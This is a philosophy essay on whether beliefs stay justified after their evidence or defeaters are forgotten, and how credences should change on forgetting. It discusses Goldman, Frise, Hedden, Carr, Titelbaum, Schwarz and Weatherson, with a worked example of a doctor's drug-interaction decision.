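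How many lapses count as rational depends on how finely we divide situations into the rows of the table. If rows are as specific as "choosing a drug when tired, with B halfway down the list", every lapse counts as rational. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to explain as much of the person's rational behavior as possible, but coarse enough that the table doesn't just list everything she might do. This is reasonable advice for explaining behavior, but it doesn't settle which division to use when we are judging a prescription. A hospital might reasonably put all prescribing decisions in one row.

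There is a better way to criticize the doctor, which works even with separate rows. She can change her situation by asking herself whether the drugs interact, and this takes a few seconds. Suppose she thinks that if a pair of drugs is dangerous, there is an even chance that she has read about it and would remember when she asked. Suppose also that she never seems to remember a danger that isn't real. If she asks before choosing, her expected value is

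0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × −100) = 8.86,

compared with 7.8 if she doesn't ask. She should therefore ask, even though she is choosing a headache drug and has no idea what she will remember. Her mistake is that she didn't put an obvious and nearly free question to herself, and she can recognize this as a mistake by the standards of the row she was in. If she does ask and nothing comes back, she can still look the drugs up.

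## Beliefs whose evidence has been forgotten

The doctor who has forgotten the article can still warn a colleague about drugs A and B. Most people have many beliefs like hers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the example of a man who is certain that his acquaintance is called Fred, but cannot say whether he learned the name from Fred or from a friend.

Alvin Goldman used such beliefs to argue against internalism in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). In his example, Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the *New York Times* science section last year and justifiably came to believe that broccoli is good for people. She has since forgotten where she learned this and has found no other evidence for or against it. Goldman held that her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it. He thought this was presumably because she acquired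 the belief properly. But internalists, as he understood them, can justify her belief only by her present mental states, which no longer include a memory of the article.

Goldman then considered a Sally who got her belief from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and has forgotten that she did. Like the original Sally, this tabloid Sally believes that she learned most of what she remembers in a respectable way. Goldman held that the belief she got from the tabloid is not justified.

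The two cases together are a problem for the view that justification depends only on what is in a person's mind now. If something in Sally's mind justifies her belief, tabloid Sally probably has it too, and so is also justified. If nothing does, then neither woman is justified, and nor is anyone else who has forgotten where they learned something.

Goldman supported his verdict on tabloid Sally by pointing out that she surely doesn't know that broccoli is healthy. This is weaker support than it looks, because a belief can be both justified and true without being knowledge. Suppose you see someone in a postal worker's uniform and conclude that your mail will arrive soon. He is trying on a Halloween costume, but the real postal worker happens to be around the corner. Your belief is justified and true, but you don't know that your mail will arrive soon. Tabloid Sally could be in a similar position,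 so the case against her has to rest on the idea that a belief with a bad origin remains unjustified.

### Two claims about the lost article

When people say that the article "still counts" for Sally, they may mean either of two things:

- The possession claim is that what she read in the article is still part of her evidence.
- The history claim is that her having had this evidence explains why her belief is justified today.

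The possession claim is hard to defend. Even on the wide view, a person's evidence includes only what they have stored, and Sally no longer has the article stored. If the article were still her evidence, it would also support other conclusions, such as that the *Times* wrote about broccoli last year, which she has no reason to believe.

Goldman made only the history claim. Tyler Burge and David Owens also accept it, since they think a belief can inherit its justification from the past. Feldman and Conee reject both claims. They agree that the article affected Sally's mind, but they think only those effects matter now. Matthew McGrath, who defends conservatism, makes neither claim, though his theory is historical. He thinks the relevant fact about Sally's past is that she believed broccoli is healthy, whatever evidence she had.

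A case in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise 2017) helps to test the two claims. Years ago a woman read a textbook called *United States History* and formed a justified belief from it. She still has the belief, but she has forgotten the book and has no other direct evidence. Today she discovers that *United States History* is mostly false. Is her belief still justified?

If the book were still her evidence, the discovery should destroy her justification, just as it would if she remembered reading the book. Some philosophers, including Thomas Senor, accept this result. Frise objects by giving the woman a twin who learned the same thing from a different book, *American History*. The twin also finds out at noon that *United States History* is worthless. The two women now have the same evidence, are equally competent and form their beliefs in equally reliable ways. Neither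 can see any connection between the discovery and her belief. It is very odd to think that only one of them has just lost her justification. And since people are bad at remembering their sources, all of us would lose justification like this whenever we learned that some book or website was unreliable.

The history claim allows a different answer. Gilbert Harman and McGrath think that discrediting forgotten evidence leaves the belief's justification intact. Frise finds this awkward as well, because nobody who knows that the textbook is worthless can justifiably base a new belief on it, yet a woman who did so years ago and has forgotten the textbook may keep hers. He suggests that forgotten evidence doesn't justify beliefs. But this difference seems reasonable here. Someone who relied on the textbook now could see what was wrong with doing so, whereas the woman who has forgotten it can't connect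 the news that it is worthless with her belief. This test counts against the possession claim but not the history claim.

### What Sally still has

Time-slice theorists have to find something in the present that justifies Sally's belief. On John Pollock's view, her seeming to recall that broccoli is healthy gives her defeasible justification for believing it. In their reply to Goldman, Feldman and Conee similarly pointed to how vivid the recollection is and how confident she feels about it. Recollection is being compared here to perception, which also presents things to us as being so.

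Others who think that a seeming recollection justifies a belief give different reasons why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that it does so because it persists, even in the face of evidence that it is inaccurate. On another view, the recollection justifies Sally in thinking that she once had a justified belief about broccoli, and that in turn supports her belief now. Her past plays an indirect role on this view, because the support comes from her present reason to think that she once had good grounds, whether or not she did.

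Feldman and Conee also thought Sally would have other evidence. She has reason to think that she usually believes things for good reasons and that her memory is fairly accurate. Besides, it is common knowledge that broccoli is healthy, so she could easily find more support. The point about common knowledge depends too much on Goldman's choice of example. Few people know about the doctor's two drugs, but the doctor's belief seems no less justified than Sally's. The appeal to a good track record is more general, though it may require too much of children. David Annis, who favored a historical theory, argued that a child can have justified beliefs from memory without being sophisticated enough to explain what justifies them.

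Tabloid Sally has all of these things too. Her recollection is as vivid, and as far as she can tell, her track record is as good. So on this view her belief is justified, and Feldman and Conee accept that forgetting can make an unjustified belief justified. Michael Huemer found this counterintuitive. He imagined adopting a belief by wishful thinking and seeming to remember it the next day, without knowing how he had acquired it. The belief was unjustified when he adopted it, so if it is justified the next day, that is only because time has passed and he has forgotten its source.

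McGrath's conservatism gives the same verdicts without relying on any experience of remembering, since both women already believe that broccoli is healthy and have no reason to stop. In McGrath's phrase, such beliefs are "innocent until proven guilty". Critics object that Sally would then have justification from two sources, her earlier belief and her recollection, and would become better justified merely by remembering. McGrath replies that two sources can each be enough to justify a belief without justifying it more strongly together. Ted Poston instead limits conservatism to beliefs for which a person has no evidence either way. If seeming to remember is evidence, his version doesn't apply to Sally while she is thinking about broccoli.

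A time-slice theorist who wants to separate the two women can look at what else Sally has retained. Isolated beliefs tend not to last. Suppose a friend's old telephone number keeps coming into a man's head, but he has forgotten everything connected with it. At first it feels like a memory, but he soon treats it as noise and eventually stops thinking of it. A belief that survives for years usually has support from the person's other beliefs and dispositions. Sally probably still reads the science pages, pays attention to sensible reports about diet and can tell a good source from a bad one. These dispositions once led her to good evidence about broccoli and are likely to lead her to more. Tabloid Sally probably still trusts the tabloid, which is no better a basis for keeping her belief than it was for forming it.

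On this account, Sally's present dispositions justify her belief, but tabloid Sally's do not. If tabloid Sally has since learned about nutrition and started reading better magazines, her belief may have become justified, and few people would object to that. The account also implies that Sally's belief would be unjustified if she had kept only the feeling of remembering. Its defenders can accept this because they think people are rarely in that state for long.

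This is an ingenious way to treat the women differently without appealing to their pasts, but it has two weaknesses. First, a person can be likely to find evidence without having it, as Goldman's example of the train passenger with his eyes shut shows. Second, good reading habits are a trait of a person rather than of any particular belief. Suppose a careful reader of the *Times* once believed what a tabloid said about broccoli and then forgot where she had read it. Her present dispositions may be just like Sally's. Her belief would then be justified too on this account, so Goldman's problem remains for careful people who once relied on a bad source.

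### Inherited justification

Historical theories can easily distinguish between the two women. These theories share a commitment to preservationism, which Frise describes as an orthodoxy that had gone unchallenged for over forty years. On this view, Sally's belief was justified when she put the newspaper down, and her memory has preserved the justification along with the belief. Goldman bases this on the reliability of memory, but preservationists who are not reliabilists don't need to.

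Burge's case for inheritance starts from reasoning. "Any reasoning in time must rely on memory," he wrote. By the fortieth line of a proof, a mathematician is no longer thinking about why the third line is true. If the third line had lost its support when her attention moved on, she would not be entitled to the conclusion. Burge thinks that memory preserves this support. A time-slice theorist can answer that she now seems to remember having established the third line, and that this is enough. Thomas Kelly raises a problem for that answer with the case of someone who makes a serious error in a long piece of reasoning and ends up in the same mental state as someone who made no error. A time-slice theorist who ties justification to present mental states has to say that the two are equally justified in their conclusions, which most mathematics teachers would deny.

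Simplicity favors time-slice theories, and so does the judgment that two people who are exactly alike now should be equally justified in their beliefs. That judgment made Vic, the man a demon created at noon, such a problem for historical theories.

Preservationism is a claim only about beliefs that begin well, so it doesn't imply that tabloid Sally's belief is unjustified. A negative verdict requires the further claim that memory can only preserve justification, not create it. Philosophers often call this second view "preservationism" too, which causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Goldman and Owens among those who hold both views. Together the two views imply that tabloid Sally gets no justification from memory, because there was none to preserve. Burge's argument about proofs supports only the claim that memory preserves justification, so by itself it doesn't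 show whether her belief is justified.

Even Goldman's reliabilism may not support his verdict that Tabloid Sally's belief is unjustified. Frise argued in 2021 that if memory reconstructs what it supplies, it can give a person a second cause for a belief she already has. Sally may have kept the belief she got from the *Enquirer* while her memory also rebuilds the same conclusion in some generally reliable way. Her belief would then have a reliable cause, and a reliabilist would have to call it justified.

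Philosophers also disagree about how much justification survives. Owens held that a preserved belief stays at least as justified as it was at first. But suppose the article had described several large trials in detail, and Sally could once recount them but no longer can. Plausibly, she should now be at least a little less confident. Huemer thought that justification falls over time because each day brings new chances of error. Goldman could accept some decline, as long as the belief keeps some justification.

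Frise supports the point with an example of three men who have each kept a justified belief about the same matter. When asked about it, the first man recalls the answer immediately and vividly, and the second recalls it only dimly. The third recalls nothing and doesn't even feel that he knows the answer. The second man should be less confident than the first, because ease of recall is a rough guide to how much confidence a memory deserves. But if recalling nothing doesn't reduce inherited justification, the third man is better justified than the second, and it would be strange if remembering less could make someone better justified.

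A preservationist could say that the third man, like Kate in her exam, merely can't retrieve what he has stored. Even then, he should suspend judgment until it comes back to him, as Margo should with her telephone number. Preservationism is much more convincing about Sally, because she can recall her belief whenever she likes.

### Forgotten defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a belief or the grounds for it, and people can forget defeaters too. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you see boxes in the basement in the morning. Later your spouse tells you that the children have taken them all outside to build a fort. You forget the conversation and still believe the boxes are in the basement. Philosophers usually also treat cases like tabloid Sally's as forgotten defeat, since she has forgotten that she never had a good reason for her belief.

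Alexander Jackson's view of such cases is "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a belief recalled from memory is no better justified than it was when it was stored, whatever the person has since forgotten. Senor agrees that merely keeping a belief shouldn't make it justified. He argues by parity that since forgetting the support for a belief doesn't lower its justification, as Sally's case shows, forgetting the reasons to doubt it shouldn't raise it.

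Richard Feldman and McGrath think that a forgotten defeater no longer matters. They argue that if you have forgotten your reason to doubt that there are boxes in the basement, you should keep believing that they are there, because you have no reason to give up the belief and suspending judgment would mean ignoring your vivid recollection of them. The exception is when you remember that your spouse told you something that cast doubt on the belief, but not what it was. You then still have a defeater, because a reason to think that you had a reason for doubt is itself a reason for doubt.

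Jennifer Lackey rejects Senor's parity, arguing that losing support and losing doubt can affect justification differently. She also thinks that someone who knows she is generally a careful believer has support for a memory of uncertain origin, even if she has forgotten a defeater for it. These two points fit together. When Sally forgets the article, her recollection and her good record take its place, so she has roughly as much support as before. When you forget your spouse's testimony, no other reason for doubt takes its place, so you are left with the memory of the boxes and nothing against it. If people should go by the reasons they still have, forgetting support may make little difference to justification, while forgetting a doubt makes a large difference.

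Senor's parity holds only if forgotten considerations still count for or against a belief. Time-slice theorists deny this, so parity can't be a neutral argument against them. Preservationists are not in a strong position to complain about forgetting either. If Harman and McGrath are right about the textbook, the woman who has forgotten it keeps a justification that she would have lost had she remembered. Forgetting doesn't justify a belief that was unjustified, but it can protect a justified belief from evidence that would otherwise undermine it. Frise thinks this deprives preservationism of one of its main attractions, the implication that ignorance never helps.

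The boxes case and the tabloid case also deserve different treatment. You had a good reason for your belief about the boxes, which your spouse's report outweighed for a time. Senor can say that forgetting the report created no new support and only removed what was blocking the support you already had. He gave this reply to Lackey's similar case, in which a person loses a misleading defeater. Tabloid Sally had no earlier support that forgetting could restore. If her belief is justified now, the justification must come from remembering itself or from her general record, which is much harder to accept than the verdict about the boxes.

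Sinan Dogramaci offers a different defense of people who forget. He thinks we call beliefs unjustified to make one another's testimony more trustworthy. Criticizing someone who can't remember how she formed a belief won't achieve this, so he concludes that it is a mistake to call her belief unjustified. But even if there is no point in scolding tabloid Sally, her friends may want to know that her claim about broccoli came from a tabloid, and calling her belief unjustified would be one way to warn them.

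Huemer and later Senor suggested a compromise: memory can justify a new belief but not an unjustified one that it has simply stored. Tabloid Sally has never stopped believing that broccoli is healthy, so her recollection doesn't justify her belief. Had she stopped for a night and formed the belief again in the morning because she seemed to remember it, she might be justified. A one-night gap seems too small to make that difference. The compromise also assumes that there are stored beliefs. If Frise is right that people mostly rebuild beliefs when they need them, nearly every remembered belief is new, and the compromise denies justification to very few of them.

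### Maria's options

Barnett examines the argument from the lack of alternatives in a case that he takes from the philosopher John Greco. Last year Maria came to believe, for bad reasons, that Dean Martin is Italian. She has long since forgotten what they were, and she has no other reason to doubt it. The argument runs:

1. Maria is not now in a position to justifiably revise her belief.
2. If she is not in a position to justifiably revise it, then she is in a position to justifiably hold it.
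3. Therefore, she is in a position to justifiably hold it.

Barnett rejected the corresponding first premise about Kim, who could still find his fallacy if he reopened his inquiry. Maria can't find her bad reasons however long she thinks about Dean Martin, so Barnett accepts that she can't justifiably revise her belief. Her inability to say what it is based on is not enough reason to drop it. Otherwise Sally should drop hers too, and so should anyone who is sure of an acquaintance's name.

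The second premise assumes that at least one attitude must be open to Maria. A diachronic internalist, who thinks that past mental states can bear on present justification, has to resist it. He might say that people face such dilemmas only through their own fault. Tamron, who trusted a crank meteorologist, did nothing wrong, so she must have a justifiable option, whereas Maria created her own difficulty by believing something for bad reasons. Barnett sees some truth in this idea, which arguably goes back to Aquinas. But he worries that it still amounts to telling Maria both not to believe and not to withhold belief, which is inconsistent advice even if she is to blame.

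He prefers to question whether keeping and revising the belief are Maria's only options. She has been around since last year, and over that period she had four:

- form the belief last year and keep it now;
- form it last year and drop it now;
- withhold belief last year and change her mind now;
- withhold belief last year and continue to withhold it now.

Clearly she should have taken the last of these options and withheld belief, which was the justified course all along. Had she done so, she would have no belief to revise today. So it can be true that she ought not to revise her belief without it following that she is permitted to keep it.

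The obvious objection is that Maria cannot change the past. Barnett considers two ways to develop this objection, one of which draws on an example from Holly Goldman. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She ought to stay in her lane, but she is going to change lanes illegally. If she changes lanes, she will disrupt the traffic less by accelerating. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she will hit the truck. One might argue that she should accelerate, because she will change lanes, and if she changes lanes she should accelerate. Similarly, one might argue that Maria should keep her belief, because she did form it, and if she formed it she should keep it.

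Whether this works depends on how we read the conditional. Let C stand for "Jones changes lanes", A for "Jones accelerates" and O for "it ought to be that". There are two readings:

- narrow scope: C → O(A)
- wide scope: O(C → A)

On the narrow reading, C implies O(A), so Jones should accelerate. The wide reading rules out only changing lanes without accelerating. Jones could comply by staying in her lane, so it doesn't follow that she should accelerate. Barnett gives the conditional about Maria the wide reading. He can then accept that, given what she did last year, keeping the belief is better than dropping it, and still deny that she ought to keep it.

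The other objection is that half of each of Maria's options is a year in the past, while all of Jones's options are still ahead of her. It seems more natural to say that Maria faced one choice last year and faces another today, which is only whether to keep the belief or drop it. Barnett answers, tentatively, that all thinking takes time. To form a belief on good evidence, a person has to consider the evidence, recall what else is relevant and go through several steps, often in inner speech. People don't ordinarily run through a whole demonstration in a single uninterrupted movement of thought, as Descartes hoped they could with practice. Once we allow an option to last for several minutes, we can't easily find a principled reason why it can't last for a year.

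The reply is right about thinking but doesn't quite answer the objection, because Maria's case would be just as troubling if she had formed the belief five minutes ago and then completely forgotten why. The problem seems to be that she can't go back to her reasons and correct a mistake in them, whereas a mathematician halfway through a proof can go back and correct the third line.

Even so, Barnett claims only that the argument for Maria's belief is inconclusive, and he has shown that much. He and his opponents can agree that keeping the belief is the better of the two things Maria can do today. They disagree about whether that is enough to justify the belief, or whether keeping it must also be part of a course she should have taken from the start. Suppose the doctor got her warning about the drugs from a worthless pamphlet that she has since forgotten. If she asks what to believe before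 she writes the prescription, she can choose only among the options she has now, and she should go on believing that the drugs are dangerous together. A colleague who remembers her reading the pamphlet can reasonably say that she should never have believed it.

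## What probabilities should reflect after forgetting

Even if the doctor who has forgotten the article should go on believing that drugs A and B are dangerous together, we still have to work out how confident she should now be. Her choice depends on this, because drug A is better only if the probability of danger is below about 0.036. Her probability was 0.02 before she read the article and 0.90 afterwards.

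### Conditionalization

A credence is a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. Bayesians describe a person's beliefs by her credences and hold that these should obey the laws of probability. Their usual rule for changing them is conditionalization. When a person learns E and nothing more, her new probability for any hypothesis H should equal her old probability for H given E:

new P(H) = old P(H given E) = old P(H and E) ÷ old P(E).

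Suppose that before reading the article, the doctor thought such an article had a probability of 0.882 of reaching her if the drugs were dangerous together, and 0.002 if they were safe. Her probability that the drugs were dangerous and such an article would reach her was then 0.02 × 0.882 = 0.01764. Her probability that they were safe and such an article would reach her was 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00196. Reading the article rules out every possibility in which no such article reached her. The two remaining probabilities add up to 0.0196, so her new probability of danger is 0.01764 ÷ 0.0196 = 0.90.

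Conditionalization has no corresponding step for losing E, because it applies only when a person learns something. Once the doctor has conditionalized on E, she gives zero probability to every possibility in which E is false, so nothing she learns later can lower E's probability from 1. She can't go back by conditionalizing on "not E", because that would require dividing by zero. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden objects that the rule therefore assumes a person never loses evidence.

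Hedden argues that even if conditionalization doesn't cover forgetting, we still need a theory of what to believe afterwards. Richard Jeffrey devised a more flexible rule for experiences that change a person's probabilities without making her certain of anything. We can use it to describe any episode of forgetting by listing every possibility with its new probability, but this doesn't explain why the new probabilities are right.

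### The forgotten dinner and the road to Shangri La

William Talbott gave a well-known example of ordinary forgetting in 1991. While he is eating spaghetti for dinner, he is certain that he is eating it. A year later he has forgotten what he ate that evening. If he has spaghetti about one evening in ten, it now seems right for him to give a probability of about 0.1 to having eaten it that night. But he has learned nothing since that bears on that dinner, so conditionalization requires him to stay certain. Hedden calls the result crazy in a similar case about a forgotten bowl of cereal, and most people will agree.

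In 2003 Frank Arntzenius published a stranger case, about a traveler to Shangri La. Two roads lead there, one by the mountains and one by the sea. Guardians toss a fair coin and send him by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if tails. If he goes by the sea, they replace his memories of the journey with memories of the mountains as he arrives. If he goes by the mountains, they leave his memory alone, so he forgets nothing. They explain all of this before he sets out.

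Suppose the coin lands heads. On the way the traveler can see the mountains, so he is certain of heads. When he arrives nothing happens to him, and he learns nothing new about his route. Conditionalization therefore requires him to remain certain. Arntzenius argues that his probability for heads should drop to 1/2, because he would have the same memories whichever way he had come. If his present memories are his evidence, the calculation is

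(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, calls the traveler Hugh and adds an observer, Laurie, who watches the journey remotely through a camera in Hugh's glasses. The guardians can't alter Laurie's memory. That night Laurie can be sure that Hugh came by the mountains, but Hugh can't, though both saw the same scenery. The natural explanation is that each must now rely on memory, and only Hugh has been told that his may be false.

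### Three answers for the doctor

Unlike Talbott, who has no idea what he ate, the doctor still seems to remember that the drugs are dangerous together. If she ignored this apparent memory and used only her other evidence, mainly that most pairs of common drugs are safe, her probability would return to 0.02. That is right for someone who has lost every trace of the warning, but it would be right for her only if her evidence were limited to what she still has and seeming to remember something were not evidence.

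That second assumption is hard to defend if the doctor is usually careful about drug interactions. As with Sally and the broccoli, her good record then gives her reason to trust what she seems to remember. Schwarz (2025) makes the same point in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* about beliefs whose source a person has forgotten.

She can instead treat her apparent memory as new evidence. Suppose that she would have it with probability 0.8 if the drugs were dangerous together and 0.01 if they weren't. Then the probability of danger is

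(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.016 ÷ 0.0258 ≈ 0.62.

This answer suits someone who thinks a person's credences should depend on her present evidence, including her apparent memories.

Her remaining option is to keep her old conclusion, 0.90. This fits historical theories, because she reached that conclusion properly and has had no reason to change it since.

The probability is 0.62 rather than 0.90 entirely because of false memories. The figures 0.8 and 0.01 roughly fit a doctor who would retain the warning nine times in ten if she had read it, and would seem to remember such a warning 0.8% of the time if she hadn't. Ordinary forgetting doesn't lower the probability, because she is equally likely to retain a warning she has read whether the drugs are dangerous or safe. If she never had false memories, her apparent memory would support exactly 0.90. If she had them 5% of the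 time, it would support only about 0.24, but she should still choose the alternative drug. Drug A would be the better choice despite her apparent memory only if she seemed to remember warnings about more than four in ten safe pairs.

### Norms for a single time

Hedden defends an answer like 0.62 as part of a general time-slice theory, on which all requirements of rationality concern one time only.

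One of his two arguments is the synchronic internalist's appeal to a person's present perspective, and the other comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one such puzzle, a machine scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her, and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is one of the duplicates, both or neither. Conditionalization requires the duplicate in Los Angeles to follow the original woman's credences only if they are the same person. But the duplicate can surely use her present evidence to work out what to believe about the weather, without first settling whether she is the original woman.

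Hedden replaces conditionalization with a rule that applies at a single time. Let P be the uniquely rational set of probabilities to have before any evidence. A person whose total evidence is now E should give each hypothesis H a probability of P(H given E). As long as her evidence only grows, this produces the changes that conditionalization requires. When she forgets something, E shrinks, and her probabilities should change to match. Hugh should be at 1/2 on arrival because his evidence is then an apparent memory that he would have had either way.

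Sarah Moss also treats conditionalization as a rule about a single time. She calls it "naïve" to read it literally as a rule connecting a person's later credences with her earlier ones. She agrees that Hugh's credence should be 1/2, since he can no longer trust his apparent memory.

Anyone who holds a view like this has to explain what is wrong with Hedden's character Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favorite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in one day without getting any new evidence. Hedden argues that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, so Frank must be wrong at most of these times. This is a strong claim, since many philosophers think that reasonable jurors can disagree about the same evidence. Hedden replies that jurors who hear the same testimony still have different background information and memories, and that someone can fall short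 of ideal rationality without being crazy. He may be right, but he acknowledges that nobody has stated formal principles that pick out the one rational starting point, so the doctor can't look up the uniquely correct replacements for 0.8 and 0.01.

### Norms that connect different times

Carr, in *Don't Stop Believing*, argues that single-time views make it too easy to get rid of inconvenient evidence. In Carr's example, a man has strong views about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, but involuntarily loses all his beliefs about it, and it has no lasting effect on his confidence. On Hedden's view, he is now as rational as someone who never heard of the study. Carr thinks the man's case is a standard example of irrationality.

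Hedden can criticize the man for any moment when he had the study in mind and didn't lower his confidence. But if it left his mind before he could respond, Hedden has to say that he did nothing irrational. That verdict seems wrong if he lost the study *because* it was unwelcome, but less clearly so if he just has a bad memory. Carr recognizes that discarding evidence may be psychologically different from forgetting it, and the doctor had no motive for losing her article.

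Carr's other main example is a woman whose beliefs change at random every minute or so. Asked where she is from, she says Orlando, a minute later Paris, and then Guelph. At each moment her beliefs fit together perfectly, but Carr thinks she is obviously doing worse than someone whose beliefs are stable. A defender of single-time norms could say that her beliefs change only because her evidence does, so she is unfortunate but not irrational. Hedden says the same of someone when an evil demon keeps changing her experiences and memories. Carr replies that this defense assumes a particular account of what the woman's evidence is. Under the rule Carr explores, a person should change her credences only in response to new evidence, and her evidence includes everything she has received, even if she can no longer access it.

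That rule favors 0.90 for the doctor. But it also implies that an ideal doctor would have remembered the article, so keeping 0.90 doesn't fully satisfy it. Nobody satisfies it for a whole lifetime. Carr thinks this is no objection, because we regard believing all the consequences of our beliefs as an ideal even though nobody does it. For people who fall short, Carr draws a comparison with traffic laws, which require drivers not to get speeding tickets, but also require those who get one to pay it. Similarly, a person should be coherent both over time and at each time, and if she can't manage both, she should at least be coherent now. If the doctor can no longer tell how confident she used to be, this fallback requirement might apply to her, and then Carr and Hedden could both recommend 0.62.

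Michael Titelbaum, in his book *Quitting Certainties*, instead changes the rule so that it covers forgetting. When someone loses E and gains no new certainty, his rule runs conditionalization backwards:

new P(H given E) = old P(H).

If the doctor now supposes that such an article reached her, she should still give danger a probability of 0.90. To find how confident she should be without that supposition, Titelbaum also compares her with herself before she read the article. If her certainties are the same as they were then, she should return to 0.02. If she is also certain that she seems to remember a warning, her probability should be the one she would earlier have given danger on that assumption, about 0.62. The rule also gives Hugh a probability of 1/2, because he knew before he set out that he would arrive with mountain memories. It explains what is wrong with Fickle Frank, whose opinions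 change while his certainties stay the same, without assuming that evidence supports only one set of credences. Hedden concedes that both theories may give the right results but thinks his own is simpler. Titelbaum's looks better suited to people who reasonably start from different credences. It won't satisfy Carr, though, because it allows the man to discard the study and return to his old level of confidence.

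### Keeping a belief without the evidence

Schwarz also reaches 0.90, but for a different reason. He can accept that forgotten evidence is no longer evidence, because he denies that beliefs should always match a person's evidence. In his main example, you spend a week building an exact copy of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. The copy has all your apparent memories. On assumptions many internalists accept, your evidence is then neutral about whether you are the person or the copy. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the person, since you knew all along that the copy would be switched on and never took this as a reason to doubt who you were.

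His principle is, roughly, that nobody should revise a belief in response to information she rationally regarded beforehand as irrelevant to it. Taken at face value, this implies that Hugh should stay certain that the mountains were there. He knew in advance that he would arrive with memories of mountains, and this gave him no reason to doubt the mountains while he was looking at them.

Schwarz also argues that matching one's beliefs to shrinking evidence is predictably costly. Suppose the doctor has just read the article and knows that she will forget it. While her probability that the drugs are dangerous together is 0.90, she will pay £90 for a ticket that pays £100 if they are. Once she has forgotten the article and her probability has dropped to 0.62, she will sell the ticket for £62. She loses £28 whether or not the drugs are dangerous, and she could have predicted this loss when she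 bought the ticket.

Hedden replies to arguments of this kind that a person's earlier and later selves are like two people with different opinions. Two people can each make reasonable bets and jointly lose money without either being irrational, so the same could be true of two stages of one person. Schwarz thinks that an ideally rational person who cared only about her final wealth would not knowingly make a pair of trades that was sure to reduce it. He adds that nothing forces her to lower her confidence. This is true of the doctor, who forgot the article but not her conclusion.

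A related argument concerns accuracy. We can measure the inaccuracy of a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the drugs are dangerous and 0 if they are safe. From the point of view of the doctor who has just read the article, keeping 0.90 has an expected inaccuracy of

0.9 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.1 × 0.90² = 0.09.

Dropping to 0.62 has an expected inaccuracy of about 0.17, and dropping to 0.02 about 0.86, so she should hope that her later self keeps 0.90. But if her later self is at 0.62, the same calculation gives an expected inaccuracy of about 0.24 for 0.62 and 0.31 for 0.90. Each self expects her own credence to be the most accurate. The accuracy argument therefore supports 0.90 only if the earlier self's point of view has authority over the later self's, which Hedden denies.

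Keeping 0.90 also creates a problem if the doctor rereads the article without recognizing it. Her odds of danger are 9 to 1, and if the article has the same force as the first time, it multiplies them by 441, making her more than 99.9% confident from reading one article twice. To avoid this, she has to suspect that her confidence already came from something like the article and discount the article accordingly. If she were at 0.62 because of her apparent memory, rereading the article would return her to 0.90, since she would already have allowed for its being the source of the memory.

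The best case for retaining beliefs comes from examples of manipulation. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man finds a lump in his neck that may be cancer, and he wants to believe it's benign. He arranges for someone to make 100 copies of him, all with benign lumps. If his beliefs should match what he can now tell about himself, he should become confident that he is one of the copies and that his lump is therefore benign, which is an absurd way to get good news. The doctor forgot the article innocently, but someone who wanted to believe drug A was safe could get similar reassurance by arranging to forget it.

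### Sati and Joe

Weatherson argues that two people who are exactly alike now can have different evidence. In his version of Shangri La, attendants offer each traveler toast with either Vegemite or Marmite. Those who choose Vegemite go by the mountains and keep their memories. The priests dislike people who choose Marmite, so they toss a coin to decide which route those travelers take. If a Marmite eater goes by the sea, the priests later give him false memories of traveling by the mountains, choosing Vegemite and always having preferred it.

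Sati has always liked Vegemite, chooses it and goes by the mountains. Joe chooses Marmite and goes by the sea, and he arrives with memories just like hers. Only after they arrive does either of them, as they now remember things, hear about the scheme. Weatherson's argument is:

1. Sati can rationally be confident that she came by the mountains, but Joe should not be very confident that he did.
2. What it is rational for a person to believe depends entirely on her evidence.
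3. So Sati and Joe have different evidence.
4. They are alike now, so a person's evidence doesn't depend only on how she is now.

Weatherson explains the difference by holding that memory preserves evidence. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series. On his view, his evidence is the fact that they won, not that he seems to remember it. This fact became part of his evidence when he learned it and has remained so. Likewise, Sati's evidence includes the fact that she chose Vegemite, but Joe can't have such evidence because he didn't choose it. A preserved fact stops being evidence if the person forgets it or gets good reason to distrust her memory. Hugh has such a reason, since he knows that a coin toss decided whether the guardians would alter his memory. Sati knows only that they would have tossed a coin if she had chosen Marmite, and she remembers that she didn't.

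Weatherson has independent reasons for not starting from apparent memories. The doctor's 0.8 and 0.01 are estimates of how reliable her memory is, and she could only have made them by relying on memory. If every memory needed this kind of support before she could use it, she could never begin. One can avoid this regress by letting an apparent memory support a belief by itself unless there is reason to doubt it, but Weatherson thinks this still misdescribes ordinary reasoning. Suppose Tamati proves a result using a theorem he remembers. The result is pure mathematics, but if he started from the premise that he seems to remember the theorem, it would depend on an observation about his own mind.

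An internalist will reject the first step of the main argument. Joe has no more sign than Sati that anything is wrong, and if he asks whether the priests altered his memory, he will reason exactly as she does. He is in the same position as Tamron, who trusted a crank meteorologist and had no way to tell that the meteorologist was a crank. If Tamron believed what she should, it's hard to see why Joe doesn't.

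The internalist also needn't say that both travelers should be certain. Suppose that half of all travelers choose Marmite and half of those go by the sea. Then for every two people who truly remember choosing Vegemite, one falsely remembers it, and Sati and Joe might both reasonably assign a probability of 2/3 to having chosen Vegemite. Weatherson would object that this gets things backwards, because Sati knows what she chose, and what is probable for her depends on what evidence she has. But the dispute is over whether her choice is part of her evidence, so this reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that it is.

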